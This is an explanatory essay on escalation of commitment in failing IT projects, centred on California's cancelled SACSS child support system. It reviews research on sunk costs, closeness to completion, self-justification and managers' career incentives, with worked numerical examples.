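# Escalation of Commitment in Failing IT Projects, and What It Implies for Removing an AI System

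## The decision to continue or stop, and what counts as escalation

Escalation of commitment means continuing or increasing investment in a course of action despite evidence that it is failing. Psychologists and management researchers have studied it since the 1970s, and some have studied it in large computer projects since the 1990s. These projects take years, outsiders struggle to judge their condition, and someone must repeatedly decide whether to fund the next stage.

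California's Statewide Automated Child Support System (SACSS) is a well-documented example. In 1988 Congress required every state to build a computer system to collect child support from absent parents, and the federal government agreed to pay 90 percent of the development cost of systems finished by autumn 1995. California's Department of Social Services announced a $75.5 million contract with Lockheed Martin in 1992. According to Government Technology's *Big Project Woes Halt Child Support System*, the department expected the system to add as much as $11 million a month to the child support program. By 1995 the estimated cost had reached $260 million. In Fresno County, the largest pilot site, state assessors found that the software could not handle the office's daily business. Other counties abandoned it, complaining that data appeared in the wrong place and that they could not trace parents.

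In January 1997 the state hired an independent firm, Logicon, to check the system. A month later Logicon listed 1,400 problems and doubted that anyone could solve them. In April a state Assembly committee asked, in a published report, how bad a project had to get before the state's chief information officer, John Thomas Flynn, would consider ending it. Work continued. As the federal deadline, by then October 1, 1997, approached, Flynn told legislators, "The system we have now does not work." He said at the same hearing that the state and Lockheed would need until January to plan how to correct the system and extend it statewide, the Los Angeles Times reported in *State Admits Computer Woes as Penalty Deadline Nears*. He cancelled the project on November 20.

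By then, California had spent about $100 million directly, and estimates of the final cost ran as high as $345 million. The California State Auditor's *Automated Child Support System* (1998) put the cost of the failure at more than $111 million, but the Los Angeles Times' *State's Child Support Computer Plan Rejected* reported spending of $171 million over five years.

### What counts as escalation

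*Why Software Projects Escalate* (Keil, Mann and Rai, 2000) uses SACSS as its opening example of a runaway project, meaning one that has gone far beyond its budget or schedule, is hard to stop, and needs to be redirected or terminated. Escalation is the organization's decision to keep paying for such a project.

Researchers had usually defined escalation as continued commitment to a chosen course in spite of negative feedback. Keil and colleagues thought the earlier literature left unclear whether the decision-maker must have received that feedback, and their definition does not require it. On their definition, escalation occurs when information about serious trouble (in cost, schedule, functionality or quality) exists somewhere in the organization, the organization fails to process it properly, and what looks like a failing project therefore continues. The project may keep its funding because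 subordinates hid the bad news from the decision-maker, which researchers call the mum effect, or because the decision-maker heard the news and discounted it, which they call the deaf effect.

The researchers also had a practical reason, because they were about to survey information systems auditors, who check an organization's computer systems and projects. An auditor can more easily say whether a project was in trouble than what an executive knew about it. The researchers asked each auditor for a troubled project that kept receiving resources although, in the auditor's judgment, the organization should have discontinued or redirected it. Since the trouble had to be visible to someone besides the respondent, they dropped seven cases in which the auditor reported that nobody else in the organization believed there was a problem.

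A definition tied to one person's knowledge would be awkward to apply to SACSS. The state data center that ran the project had Logicon's list in February 1997. Elaine Alquist, who chaired the Assembly committee, said that neither the state nor the vendor gave legislators any indication that month of how bad things were, and that legislators still did not know at a hearing in October. Under the 2000 definition, the state of California was escalating, and nobody has to reconstruct what each official knew. The California State Auditor also faulted the state, writing in the letter that opens *Health and Welfare Agency* (1998) that it had not acted adequately or in time on expert warnings.

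The broad definition puts an executive who ignores a damning report in the same category as one who never saw it, although the second may be deciding sensibly on the information available. The two cases need different remedies, since better reporting will do little for someone who already has the report. The survey version of the definition also depends on an auditor's opinion, given after the event, that the project should have stopped.

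De-escalation means reducing commitment to the failing course. An organization can end the project or redirect it, for instance by redefining its aims or breaking off a smaller piece that it can manage. California officials first tried to rescue the contract, negotiating with Lockheed for ten weeks over how to repair SACSS. The project ended only when the two sides could not agree on terms.

The idea of escalation came from laboratory psychology. In 1976 Barry Staw published a role-playing experiment in which people divided money between two divisions of an imaginary company, and later researchers treat it as the pioneering study. Keil, Mixon and colleagues (1994), in *Understanding Runaway Information Technology Projects*, ran experiments in more than one country to see whether people also escalated when the failing venture was an IT project, and concluded that heavy past spending may lead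 them to do so. Case studies of individual projects followed in 1995 and 1996. The survey of auditors, published in 2000, was the first large field study of escalation in software.

### The forward-looking rule

A project can be late, over budget and full of faults and still be worth finishing. To tell whether it is, the organization has to set aside sunk costs, which are the money, time or effort it has already spent and cannot recover. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) gives the standard microeconomic principle that people should decide on current and future costs and benefits only. By this principle, an organization should continue a project only if the expected future benefit exceeds the remaining cost and no alternative is better.

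Take an invented organization that is replacing an old records system. It has spent $60 million on the replacement and needs another $40 million to finish. If the replacement works, it will be worth $100 million more to the organization than carrying on with the old system. If it fails, it will be worth nothing. The organization puts the chance of success at 30 percent. The expected benefit is the benefit on success multiplied by the chance of success, so the value of continuing is:

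0.30 × $100 million − $40 million = −$10 million

Stopping costs nothing more and brings in nothing, so its value is zero. The organization should stop. Including the $60 million in the calculation would not change the decision, because that money is gone either way. The table shows the same choice with different amounts already spent.

| Already spent | Final balance if the organization stops | Expected final balance if it continues | Gain from continuing |
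|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | −$10 million | −$20 million | −$10 million |
| $60 million | −$60 million | −$70 million | −$10 million |
| $200 million | −$200 million | −$210 million | −$10 million |

With these figures, the break-even chance of success is 40 percent, where the expected benefit equals the remaining $40 million. If the chance were 50 percent, continuing would have an expected net value of $10 million, so the organization should go on, even though it would expect to lose $50 million on the project as a whole. Success would only recover the total outlay of $100 million. The rule can therefore favor finishing a project that the organization should never have started. Under the second condition, however, the organization should stop if it could instead buy a ready-made product with an expected net value of $15 million.

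Past spending should still inform the decision, but only as evidence. If the first $60 million bought much less than planned, the estimate of $40 million to finish is probably too low and the 30 percent may be too generous. Some money that looks sunk can also be recovered. California announced that it would seek damages from Lockheed through arbitration, and any sum it could win back only by cancelling counts as a benefit of stopping. The example also assumes that the organization commits the whole $40 million at once, but the chance to spend a little, learn more and decide again can itself be valuable.

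The numbers for SACSS are much rougher, but the rule still helps show what the decision depended on. If the estimate of $345 million was right, finishing would have cost up to about $245 million more. A working system would have recovered that amount in roughly 22 months at the $11 million a month the department had forecast in 1992. It would also have reduced the state's exposure to federal penalties, which the Los Angeles Times' *Snarled Child Support Computer Project Dies* put at up to $4 billion. On those figures, a good chance of success would have justified continuing. The case for stopping therefore required either a poor chance of success, which Logicon's findings suggested, or a better alternative. Stan Trom, who directed child support in Ventura County, argued that there was a better alternative, because he believed correcting SACSS would cost far more than launching a new system.

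The total also depends on whose costs are counted. The federal government had supplied 90 percent of the money up to the cancellation, so the project would have seemed much cheaper to a state official who counted only California's share than it did to a federal taxpayer.

Trom made the right kind of comparison, but it depended on a forecast about a system that did not yet exist. Officials hoped to complete a new system in three years. The federal government rejected the state's next plan in April 1999, and a later report by the California State Auditor records that in July 2003 the state signed an $801 million contract with IBM for the main part of a replacement. This history suggests that an organization should examine the estimate for starting over as carefully as the estimate for finishing the old project. It does not show that California should have kept SACSS, since nobody knows what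 a working version would have cost.

### Unfinished projects and systems in service

The example so far concerns a progress decision, which is a choice about whether to put more money into something unfinished. A utilization decision is a choice about whether to keep using something already paid for. Roth and colleagues separate the two by asking whether the benefits require further investment and whether they are available yet. Their example of a progress decision is the supersonic airliner Concorde, whose developers spent more because they had already spent so much, though its commercial prospects were unclear. Their example of a utilization decision is a person who would now rather go to dinner with a friend but goes to a play because the ticket cost money.

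The distinction comes from research on individual choices, many of them consumer choices, and needs some adjustment for an organization. Unlike a theater ticket, an incumbent system (the one now in service, which a replacement would displace) needs maintenance, staff and often license fees every year, so keeping it always costs money. But people benefit from the system as they use it, without having to complete anything first. Whether to withdraw an AI system already in service is a utilization decision in this sense.

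Deciding whether to fund an unfinished project differs from deciding whether to keep a bad system running, and evidence about one may not apply to the other. Roth and colleagues pooled 98 measurements of how past spending affects choices, and found that both the size of the effect and the conditions that alter it depend on the type of decision. Experiments about project funding are therefore a weak basis for predicting how long an organization will keep a bad system.

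An organization in the middle of a replacement faces both decisions at once. In the invented example, stopping the replacement saves an expected $10 million but leaves the old records system in place, faults included. The organization then has to decide whether to keep that system, repair it, or retire it and work some other way. The two decisions also affect each other. The $100 million is the value of the new system's improvement over the old one, so it rises if the old system deteriorates. At a 30 percent chance of success, finishing the replacement becomes worthwhile once the improvement exceeds about $133 million. Managers will therefore undervalue the replacement if they play down the old system's faults, and exaggerating those faults may lead them to fund a project that should end.

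In California, the unfinished project and the system in service were the same software. The state had installed SACSS in 23 counties, according to the California State Auditor's *Child Support Enforcement Program* (1999), while development for the rest continued. Some counties then dropped it. Reports at the time of the cancellation varied, from fewer than a dozen counties still using it to 17 small ones. Flynn put the figure at a third of the state's 58 counties and said their reliance on the system was one reason the decision took so long. "Termination was the last resort," he said. Those counties did need some way to handle their cases, but that need mattered much more to how the state should withdraw SACSS from them than to whether it should keep building the system for the others.

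SACSS remained in use after its contract was cancelled. In August 1998, nine months after the cancellation, the legislature passed a law to move SACSS and the separate county systems onto four interim systems while the state developed a permanent one. A year later, the California State Auditor still described the child support program as limping along under a failed statewide system.

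## Money already spent and closeness to completion

Under the forward-looking rule, the $60 million already spent on the invented records system is not in itself a reason to continue. But people are more inclined to continue an undertaking once they have put money, time or effort into it, which psychologists call the sunk-cost effect. They may also continue because the end seems near. These two causes are hard to tell apart because spending and progress usually rise together.

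### The aircraft and the theater tickets

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked college students to imagine running an airline company with a $10 million research project to build a plane that conventional radar could not detect. When the project was 90 percent complete, another firm began selling a plane that also escaped radar and was much faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10 percent of the money to finish the project. Another 60 students read about the same rival plane, but in their version the company had not started its own, and an employee proposed spending its last $1 million of research funds to develop one. Only 10 of these students said yes.

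Arkes and Blumer ran the second version again with a price of $10 million, in case a $1 million plane sounded worse than a $10 million one. The result was the same, 10 out of 60. They also wrote a version in which students judged the decision as outsiders, for a company called Acme. The share who wanted to finish the plane fell from 85 to 64 percent, but only 2 of 37 students thought Acme should start one, so most of the effect remained even when students were not imagining themselves in charge.

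Students asked about the nearly finished plane also gave it a better chance of financial success, 41 percent on average against 34 percent for the plane not yet begun. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the higher estimate led people to continue or whether people became more hopeful after deciding to continue. In the records system example, a seven-point increase would raise the chance of success from 30 to 37 percent and cut the expected loss of continuing from $10 million to $3 million.

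The same paper includes a field experiment on a utilization decision, using real money. The first 60 people to buy season tickets at the Ohio University Theater in 1982 paid $15 (the normal price), $13 or $8, in a random order set beforehand. The researchers excluded six people who bought as couples and counted the color-coded ticket stubs of the other 54. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays.

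This is weaker evidence than the aircraft answers. Across the whole season, price had no significant effect on attendance. The differences in the first half reached the 5 percent significance level only because the researchers used one-tailed tests, which count a difference only in the predicted direction. The $7 discount also reduced attendance no more than the $2 discount did, although its buyers had much less money to feel bad about wasting.

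Another of Arkes and Blumer's questions has a different weakness. Students imagined that they had paid for two ski trips on the same weekend, $100 for Michigan and $50 for Wisconsin, and that they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more. Slightly over half, 33 of 61, chose Michigan, which Arkes and Blumer attributed to the larger sum spent. But when they told other students that they had won a free trip to either place, and gave the same two prices, 44 of 86 still chose Michigan, although they had no money to recover. Both groups may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip.

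Arkes and Blumer used the ski question to test whether training in economics helps. An economics professor gave it to 61 students who had learned about sunk costs that semester in their textbook and lectures. A third of them chose the $100 trip, about the same share as psychology students who had never taken economics. Given the problems with the question, this result is weak evidence on its own. But Roth and colleagues pooled many later experiments and also found no significant evidence that familiarity with economic decisions weakens the sunk-cost effect.

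### Prospect theory and the records system

Arkes and Blumer explained the effect with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of how people choose between risky options. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point. Each additional dollar lost hurts less than the one before, so losing another $40 million hurts someone who is already $60 million down less than it would hurt someone who had lost nothing. People also find a sure loss especially painful and will gamble for a chance to avoid it.

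In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman published estimates that make it possible to calculate with the theory. For a gain or loss of x, and a loss that has probability p, they are:

Value of a gain = x^0.88

Value of a loss = −2.25 × x^0.88

Weight of a loss = p^0.69 ÷ (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

The exponent of 0.88 makes the value curve flatten as the sums grow. The factor of 2.25 makes a loss count for more than twice as much as an equal gain. Under the weighting formula, a 70 percent chance of a loss counts as about 59 percent.

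Suppose the manager of the records system still measures gains and losses from the day before the project began. Stopping is then a certain loss of $60 million. If the manager continues and the system works, the $100 million benefit offsets the $100 million outlay, leaving a balance of zero. If it fails, the loss is $100 million. With amounts in millions of dollars, the formula assigns a value of −82.6 to a loss of 60 and −129.5 to a loss of 100.

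With the flattening alone, continuing at a 30 percent chance of success is worth 0.70 × −129.5 = −90.6. Stopping is worth −82.6, so the manager would still stop. If the manager also underweights the chance of failure, continuing is worth 0.588 × −129.5 = −76.1, so the manager continues. The forward-looking rule requires a 40 percent chance of success. Flattening lowers the manager's threshold to about 36 percent, and adding probability weighting lowers it to about 24 percent. The factor of 2.25 doesn't affect the choice because it multiplies both sides of the comparison.

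If the manager instead accepts that the $60 million is gone and measures from today, stopping has a value of zero. Continuing offers a 30 percent chance of gaining $60 million, which is the $100 million benefit less the $40 million still to pay, and a 70 percent chance of losing $40 million. Tversky and Kahneman estimated a separate exponent of 0.61 for weighting the probability of gains. Using that exponent, the gain contributes 11.7 and the loss −34.0. The total is about −22, which is worse than zero, so the manager stops, although nothing about the project has changed.

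The next table repeats the calculation for the other amounts of past spending used earlier, with the remaining cost and the benefit unchanged.

| Past spending the manager still counts as a loss | Chance of success the rule requires | Chance of success the manager requires |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 69% |
| $10 million | 40% | 53% |
| $60 million | 40% | 24% |
| $200 million | 40% | 27% |

The temptation to continue is greatest after $60 million has been spent, when success would exactly cancel the loss. After $200 million, even success would leave the manager $140 million down, and continuing is slightly less attractive. So prospect theory does not imply that every extra dollar spent makes a project harder to stop. Arkes and Blumer point to a similar pattern at racetracks, where long shots are most popular in the last race of the day, when many bettors have lost money.

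The top row shows why telling managers to ignore past spending may not correct their decisions. A manager who ignores it, but dislikes losses as much as the 1992 estimates imply, requires a 69 percent chance of success to continue. That manager would abandon a project with a 50 percent chance, even though it is worth finishing under the forward-looking rule.

These figures illustrate a mechanism but do not predict what a real manager would do. Tversky and Kahneman fitted their estimates to people's choices between simple money gambles, whereas executives are deciding about an organization's funds. A more serious problem is that prospect theory does not specify which reference point someone will use. It can therefore explain either a manager who continues or one who stops, depending on the reference point assumed.

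The theory also does not explain why people keep counting money they cannot recover. Arkes and Blumer thought people do this to avoid appearing wasteful, because stopping would mean admitting that they had wasted the earlier money. They asked students to imagine having paid $3 for one frozen dinner and $5 for an identical one, and to choose which to eat if they had to throw the other away. Most had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and 2 chose the $3 one.

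They tested the idea again with a scenario in which the owner of a printing company has just spent $200,000 and a bankrupt competitor offers a much better press for $10,000. 49 of 64 students chose to buy the press when the owner had spent the $200,000 on delivery trucks, but only 43 of 81 did when the owner had spent it on a new press. One student who declined wrote, "I already have a good, new press that costs a lot of money." Of all their scenarios, this one is the most like replacing a system in service. The students who refused gave up a cheap improvement because it would have made a recent purchase look pointless.

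### Separating completion from spending

The unfinished aircraft was 90 percent complete as well as mostly paid for, so the students may have cared more about finishing it than about not wasting the money. That would be a completion effect, in which the wish to finish a project grows as the project seems to near its end, whatever the finished product is worth. Conlon and Garland (1993) varied spending and completion separately to see which mattered, in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*.

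In the first experiment, 582 business students played the president of a company with a $10 million budget for a material that would hide submarines from sonar. Some read that the company had already spent $1 million, $5 million or $9 million, and others read nothing about spending. They also read that the project was 10, 50 or 90 percent complete, or read nothing about progress. Each student then gave the probability that they would approve the next $1 million. Past spending had no significant effect on the average probability, which was 62, 68 and 65 percent at the three spending levels. Completion did have a significant effect, with the average rising from 60 to 64 to 72 percent as the project neared completion.

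Past spending did seem to matter when the students estimated how likely they were to commit all the money left in the budget. Their estimates averaged 37 percent after $1 million of spending and 60 percent after $9 million. But someone who has spent $9 million of a $10 million budget has only $1 million left to risk, so the answers don't separate the effect of past spending from that of future cost.

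Conlon and Garland removed that problem in a second experiment with 226 students, which used the aircraft story again. Whenever they mentioned a budget, they set it so that $9 million remained, however much the company had spent. The table gives the average probability of approving the next $1 million.

| Spent so far | 10% complete | 90% complete |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 40% | 59% |
| $9 million | 39% | 58% |

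Increasing spending ninefold made almost no difference, while moving from 10 to 90 percent complete added about 19 points. Conlon and Garland suggested that finishing the project gradually replaces making money as the goal. In the first experiment, completion mattered whether the rival product was better or worse than the company's own. So the wish to finish can help keep a healthy project going as well as a failing one, and it becomes escalation only when the project ought to stop.

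A student might reasonably prefer to fund a project that is 90 percent complete, because it should cost less to finish, and the forward-looking rule depends on the remaining cost. Conlon and Garland did not tell the students that cost, but they could have estimated it from the other figures. For the two projects that were 10 percent complete, $1 million already spent implies that the rest should cost $9 million, while $9 million already spent implies $81 million. The students were almost equally willing to fund either project, which suggests that few of them estimated the remaining cost.

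The same arithmetic also casts some doubt on the finding of no sunk-cost effect. Some students may have felt bound by the $9 million and others alarmed at how little it had bought, and these reactions could cancel out in the average. Conlon and Garland admitted that a project in this state might suggest "woeful mismanagement." They used extreme combinations to separate the effect of money spent from that of closeness to completion, but few real managers would face such a project.

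Garland and Conlon (1998), in *Too Close to Quit*, repeated the work with experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students. Completion again strongly affected their intentions to invest, and the typical sunk-cost effect did not appear. *Judgment and Decision Making in Project Continuation* compared 222 managers with substantial experience in planning and evaluating projects to 146 undergraduates. The managers had a strong tendency to continue projects, which grew with completion, while the students' decisions hardly responded to what they read about the project. Experiments that use only students may therefore understate how much closeness to completion affects people who make such decisions professionally.

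Not all researchers accept that closeness to completion explains the whole effect. Moon (2001), in *Looking forward and looking back*, proposed that past spending and the need to complete a project influence decision-makers both separately and in combination, and the responses of 340 participants supported this. The 1994 IT experiments by Keil and colleagues also suggested that past spending is a cause, but Conlon and Garland found no such effect in experiments involving sonar material and aircraft.

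Conlon and Garland offered an idea that might reconcile the two. People may respond to past spending because they believe it has brought them closer to the goal. A manager paying for software has much less to look at than an aircraft company with an airframe, and may use the money spent as a measure of progress. If so, telling people only how much an IT project has cost would also make them think it was further along, and what looked like a sunk-cost effect in the experiment would be a completion effect. The survey of auditors who described real software projects fits this reading, since closeness to completion distinguished escalated projects from others better than any rival explanation did.

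### Software that stays 90 percent complete

Software teams often report that a project is 90 percent complete and keep reporting the same figure long afterward. In *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects*, Wang attributes this "90% complete syndrome" to the difficulty of estimating how much work has been done on an intangible product. Such reports give managers the false impression that the project is nearly finished and that most of the money, time and effort it requires has already been spent.

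A report that a project is nearly complete can also mislead an unbiased manager. Suppose the team building the records system says that it is 90 percent complete. If $60 million paid for nine tenths of the work, the last tenth should cost about $6.7 million. The true figure is $40 million. A 30 percent chance of a $100 million benefit is worth more than $6.7 million, so the manager approves the spending. After spending that money, the team again reports that the system is 90 percent complete. Total spending is now $66.7 million, so the last tenth appears to cost $7.4 million, which again seems worth spending.

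Five approvals of this kind, rising from $6.7 million to $10.2 million, take total spending past $100 million. Each seems to be worth several times its cost, yet the organization should have refused a single request for the same $40 million. The forward-looking rule cannot prevent this, since the manager applies it correctly every time to a false estimate. Comparing each report with the previous one could prevent it, because after the first round the manager knows that a sum that should have finished the project did not even raise the reported percentage complete.

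Measuring progress by the share of the budget spent is no safer. When California cancelled its child support system, it had already spent more than the contract price it first announced, so by that measure the system should have been finished. But that spending was only 29 percent of the highest estimate of the final cost.

### What the pooled experiments found

Across many experiments, Roth and colleagues found an average sunk-cost effect of 0.496. This is a standardized difference, meaning the gap between groups with high and low past spending divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the high-spending group would lean further toward continuing than a random person from the low-spending group about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

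The average effect was 0.443 for progress decisions and 0.581 for utilization decisions, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two differed more clearly in how the effect changed with time. It weakened in utilization decisions as more time passed since the payment, but in progress decisions it was stronger when a long time separated the investments. Roth and colleagues warn that time itself may not cause this increase, because people usually keep putting money and effort into a long project. The project may also have come closer to completion in the meantime.

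The average effect, about half a standard deviation, is moderate, but individual results varied far more than chance would produce. Roth and colleagues describe a computer game by Friedman and colleagues in which players paid to sail to islands and dig for treasure. Most players ignored the cost of the voyage when deciding whether to keep digging or leave. Most of the pooled experiments used hypothetical stories, and only three samples consisted of non-students who were highly familiar with economic decisions. Roth and colleagues also could not separate past spending from other causes of escalation, so their average for progress decisions probably includes some of the completion effect.

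Wang and Keil (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Sunk Cost Effect on Project Escalation*, pooled 20 experiments on whether people continue projects. They found a large sunk-cost effect overall and a stronger one for IT projects than for others, possibly because it is hard to see how much of the software has been built. However, different researchers ran the experiments, and the IT experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways. The results, like those of Roth and colleagues, varied by more than sampling error would explain.

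*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) covered a wider range of research and compared the main theories of escalation. Past spending and closeness to completion are two of the many causes researchers have proposed, and responsibility for the original decision is another.

Research on company acquisitions uses real business decisions instead of students and invented scenarios. UNSW BusinessThink's *How sunk costs affect firms' investment decisions* describes Guenzel's study of 558 acquisitions by publicly held firms between 1980 and 2016. The buyers had agreed to pay with a fixed number of their own shares, so the dollar price depended on their share price on the day the deal closed. Similar deals could therefore have different sunk costs, partly by luck. Guenzel found that these costs were related to whether the firm later sold the business, although standard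 economics predicts no relationship. This finding is more relevant to keeping a system in service than to finishing one, because the firm is mostly deciding whether to keep something it has already paid for.

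## Responsibility, reputation and career incentives

Past spending and closeness to completion could influence anyone deciding whether to continue a failing project. Often, though, the person deciding is the one who approved it, and stopping means admitting a mistake. Many psychologists think such people continue to justify their original decision. Some economists and accounting researchers suggest that managers may continue without any error of judgment, because stopping would hurt their careers.

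### Staw's experiment

Self-justification means continuing a course of action to show oneself or others that the original decision was sound. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, tested for it in a role-playing exercise with 240 business students. Each student played a senior executive at a company whose profits had disappeared. Over ten years, its industrial products division had gone from a $15.3 million annual profit to a $0.8 million loss, and its consumer products division had done about as badly. The board had found an extra $10 million for research and development, all of which had to go to one division. About half the students chose the division, while the others read that another executive had already chosen it.

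The scenario then moved forward five years. Some students saw figures in which the division that received the money had returned to profit while the other had fallen further into loss. The rest saw the reverse. In both versions, the improving division finished with annual earnings of $1.3 million and the declining one with a loss of $4.2 million. Every student then had another $20 million to divide between the two divisions in any proportion.

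Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), who later worked from Staw's own materials, report in *Escalation Bias* that students who had made the first choice gave their division an average of 64.8 percent of the new money, or about $13 million, if it had done badly. If it had done well, they gave it 46.0 percent, or $9.2 million. Bad results made less difference to students who had not made the first choice, so the largest sums came from those who had chosen a division that then did badly.

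Staw's explanation drew on Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs conflict and try to reduce the conflict. Executives who believe in their own competence, and then see a decision fail, can reduce the discomfort by treating the failure as temporary. Further spending might prove the decision right. Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman (1984), in *Escalation of Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making*, looked for this process in a role-playing exercise with 183 people. Dissonance varied with responsibility for the first decision and helped explain how much money people allocated.

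People can also feel a need to look competent to others. Keil and colleagues call this social self-justification and distinguish it from psychological self-justification, in which people justify a decision to themselves. Staw's students wrote their names on their answers, so some may have been thinking about the experimenter's opinion of them.

Armstrong and colleagues point out that the students did not have enough information to work out the best investment. A division losing $4.2 million might be beyond help, or it might need the money most, so giving it 64.8 percent was not demonstrably wrong. But the students who had made the first choice saw the same figures as those who had not. If the two groups divided the money differently, something other than the divisions' prospects must have influenced them. That comparison is the important one for self-justification, and most later attempts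 to repeat the experiment did not include it.

### Attempts to repeat the experiment

Researchers have repeated Staw's exercise with many groups of people, and recently with a language model in the executive's place. Armstrong and colleagues kept Staw's financial figures but changed the spending from research to advertising or product design. They made seven comparisons with a total of 365 business students. In three of them, the second set of figures covered five quarters instead of five years, to test whether people persist because they think an investment has not yet had time to work. The table gives the average share of the $20 million that students put back into their own first choice.

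| Experiment | Spending | Period covered | Share after bad results | Share after good results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staw | Research | Five years | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Armstrong and colleagues, 1 | Advertising | Five years | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| Armstrong and colleagues, 2 | Advertising | Five years | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| Armstrong and colleagues, 2 | Advertising | Five quarters | 64.3% | 53.6% |
| Armstrong and colleagues, 3 | Advertising | Five years | 49.8% | 50.4% |
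| Armstrong and colleagues, 3 | Advertising | Five quarters | 58.1% | 54.2% |
| Armstrong and colleagues, 4 | Product design | Five years | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Armstrong and colleagues, 4 | Product design | Five quarters | 47.5% | 56.3% |

Only two of the seven differences were in the direction Staw had found, and neither was statistically significant. The overall averages were 54.1 percent after bad results and 55.2 percent after good ones. The students' written reasons mostly seemed sensible to the researchers. The students wanted to spread their risk, or to avoid an abrupt change until they knew more.

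Armstrong and colleagues also describe an earlier failure to replicate Staw's result. In 1985 Singer and Singer repeated only one of Staw's four conditions, in which people had made the first choice and it had gone badly. Their 96 participants put 46 percent of the money into their first choice, far less than the 64.8 percent in Staw's experiment. Because the study had no comparison group, it cannot show whether responsibility or bad news affected participants' decisions. The experiments by Armstrong and colleagues have a related gap, in that all their students had made the first choice.

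Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of Commitment Is Independent of Numeracy and Cognitive Reflection*, varied whether participants were responsible for the first decision. They translated Staw's scenario into Polish and recruited 425 people, then excluded those who finished in under 200 seconds or took more than 3,000, which left 365. Participants gave more money to a division that had done well, the opposite of what Staw's responsible students did. Responsibility had no detectable effect, either overall or after bad results. The sample was about 50 percent larger than Staw's and had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation.

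Staw had asked the students with responsibility to explain their first choice briefly in writing, a step that Białek and colleagues left out. Explaining a choice may itself commit people to it. But Armstrong and colleagues kept the written explanation and still found no preference for the failing division, so the omission probably does not account for the whole difference.

Other results are mixed. Białek and colleagues cite experiments that found escalation in simulated managerial decisions, and one experiment that found it among German participants but not Chinese ones. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw's results on responsibility. The study was preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to their plan before collecting data.

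If responsibility causes escalation, giving the second decision to someone new should reduce it. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt tested this in two experiments published in 2022, and FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a public database of replications, classes their result as mixed. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested this in a working organization and found only conditional support for separating the two decisions. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the same study found no bias toward failing investments, possibly because the participants were making a familiar kind of decision about selling expenses.

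The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than textbooks usually attribute to Staw. Responsibility for the original decision sometimes makes people more committed to it, but researchers have not reliably reproduced the effect, even with the original materials. Arkes and Blumer's aircraft question fits this claim, since judging as an outsider reduced students' wish to finish the plane but did not remove it. An organization should not assume that a manager who started a project can't judge it fairly, or that a newcomer will.

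### A career incentive to continue

A manager with nothing to justify may still benefit if the project continues. Economists treat this as an agency problem. A principal, such as a board, hires an agent, such as a project manager, to act on its behalf, but the two want different things and the principal cannot easily check what the agent does. The problem depends on information asymmetry, which here means that the people running a project know more about its condition than those who fund it.

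The records system shows how such a manager might reason. It needs another $40 million and has a 30 percent chance of producing a $100 million benefit, so the organization should stop. Suppose the manager gains or loses, through bonuses and promotion, 1 percent of whatever the organization gains or loses from now on. Cancelling would also cost the manager $300,000 in future earnings, because other employers would hear about it. Finishing a system that then fails would do the same damage, but the manager has an even chance of moving to another job before then and escaping the blame, so the expected damage from a failure is $150,000.

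If p is the chance of success, the manager's position in millions of dollars is:

Value of cancelling = −0.30

Value of continuing = 0.01 × (100p − 40) − 0.15 × (1 − p)

At a 30 percent chance of success, the manager expects to lose $205,000 by continuing, which is $95,000 less than by cancelling, although the organization expects to lose $10 million if the project continues. Continuing is better for the manager when the chance of success is above about 22 percent, but the organization requires 40 percent. Between those figures, the manager wants to continue a project that the organization should stop.

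The manager's threshold depends heavily on who gets the blame, and when.

| Damage to the manager from cancelling | Expected damage if the finished system fails | Chance of success the manager requires |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40% |
| $300,000 | $300,000 | 31% |
| $300,000 | $150,000 | 22% |
| $300,000 | None | 10% |
| None | $300,000 | 54% |

Even a manager who is certain to be blamed for a failed system is too willing to continue the project, because only success would avoid the damage altogether. In the last row, the organization forgives cancellations but punishes failed systems, so its managers make the opposite mistake and abandon projects worth finishing.

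A larger personal stake brings the manager's threshold closer to the organization's. If the manager's share of gains and losses rose from 1 to 5 percent and the damage stayed the same as in the original example, the threshold would rise from 22 to 36 percent. Keil and colleagues note that top executives often hold a good deal of their company's stock, while people below them hold little or none. By this reasoning, the incentive to continue should be strongest among middle managers, who are also most likely to know how the project is going.

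Delay can also benefit the manager when the project has no chance of success. Suppose another year costs the organization $5 million and the manager has an even chance of leaving during that year. Waiting costs the manager 1 percent of the $5 million, or $50,000, but halves the expected damage from cancellation, which saves $150,000, for a net gain of $100,000. If the manager doesn't find a new job that year, the same calculation favors waiting another year.

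These calculations don't include the $60 million already spent, so this manager is not committing the sunk-cost error. But cancelling a project after spending $60 million is probably more embarrassing than after spending $6 million. If the damage from cancellation grows with past spending, the manager will be more reluctant to stop expensive projects, and observers might mistake career concerns for a sunk-cost effect.

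Accounting researchers developed this explanation as a rival to Staw's. Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut argued in 1989 that if able managers tend to have better information when they choose a project, an employer who sees a manager abandon one will think less of that manager's ability. A manager who privately learns that a project is failing may therefore continue it to keep the employer from finding out. The organization then loses money even though both the manager and the employer reason correctly.

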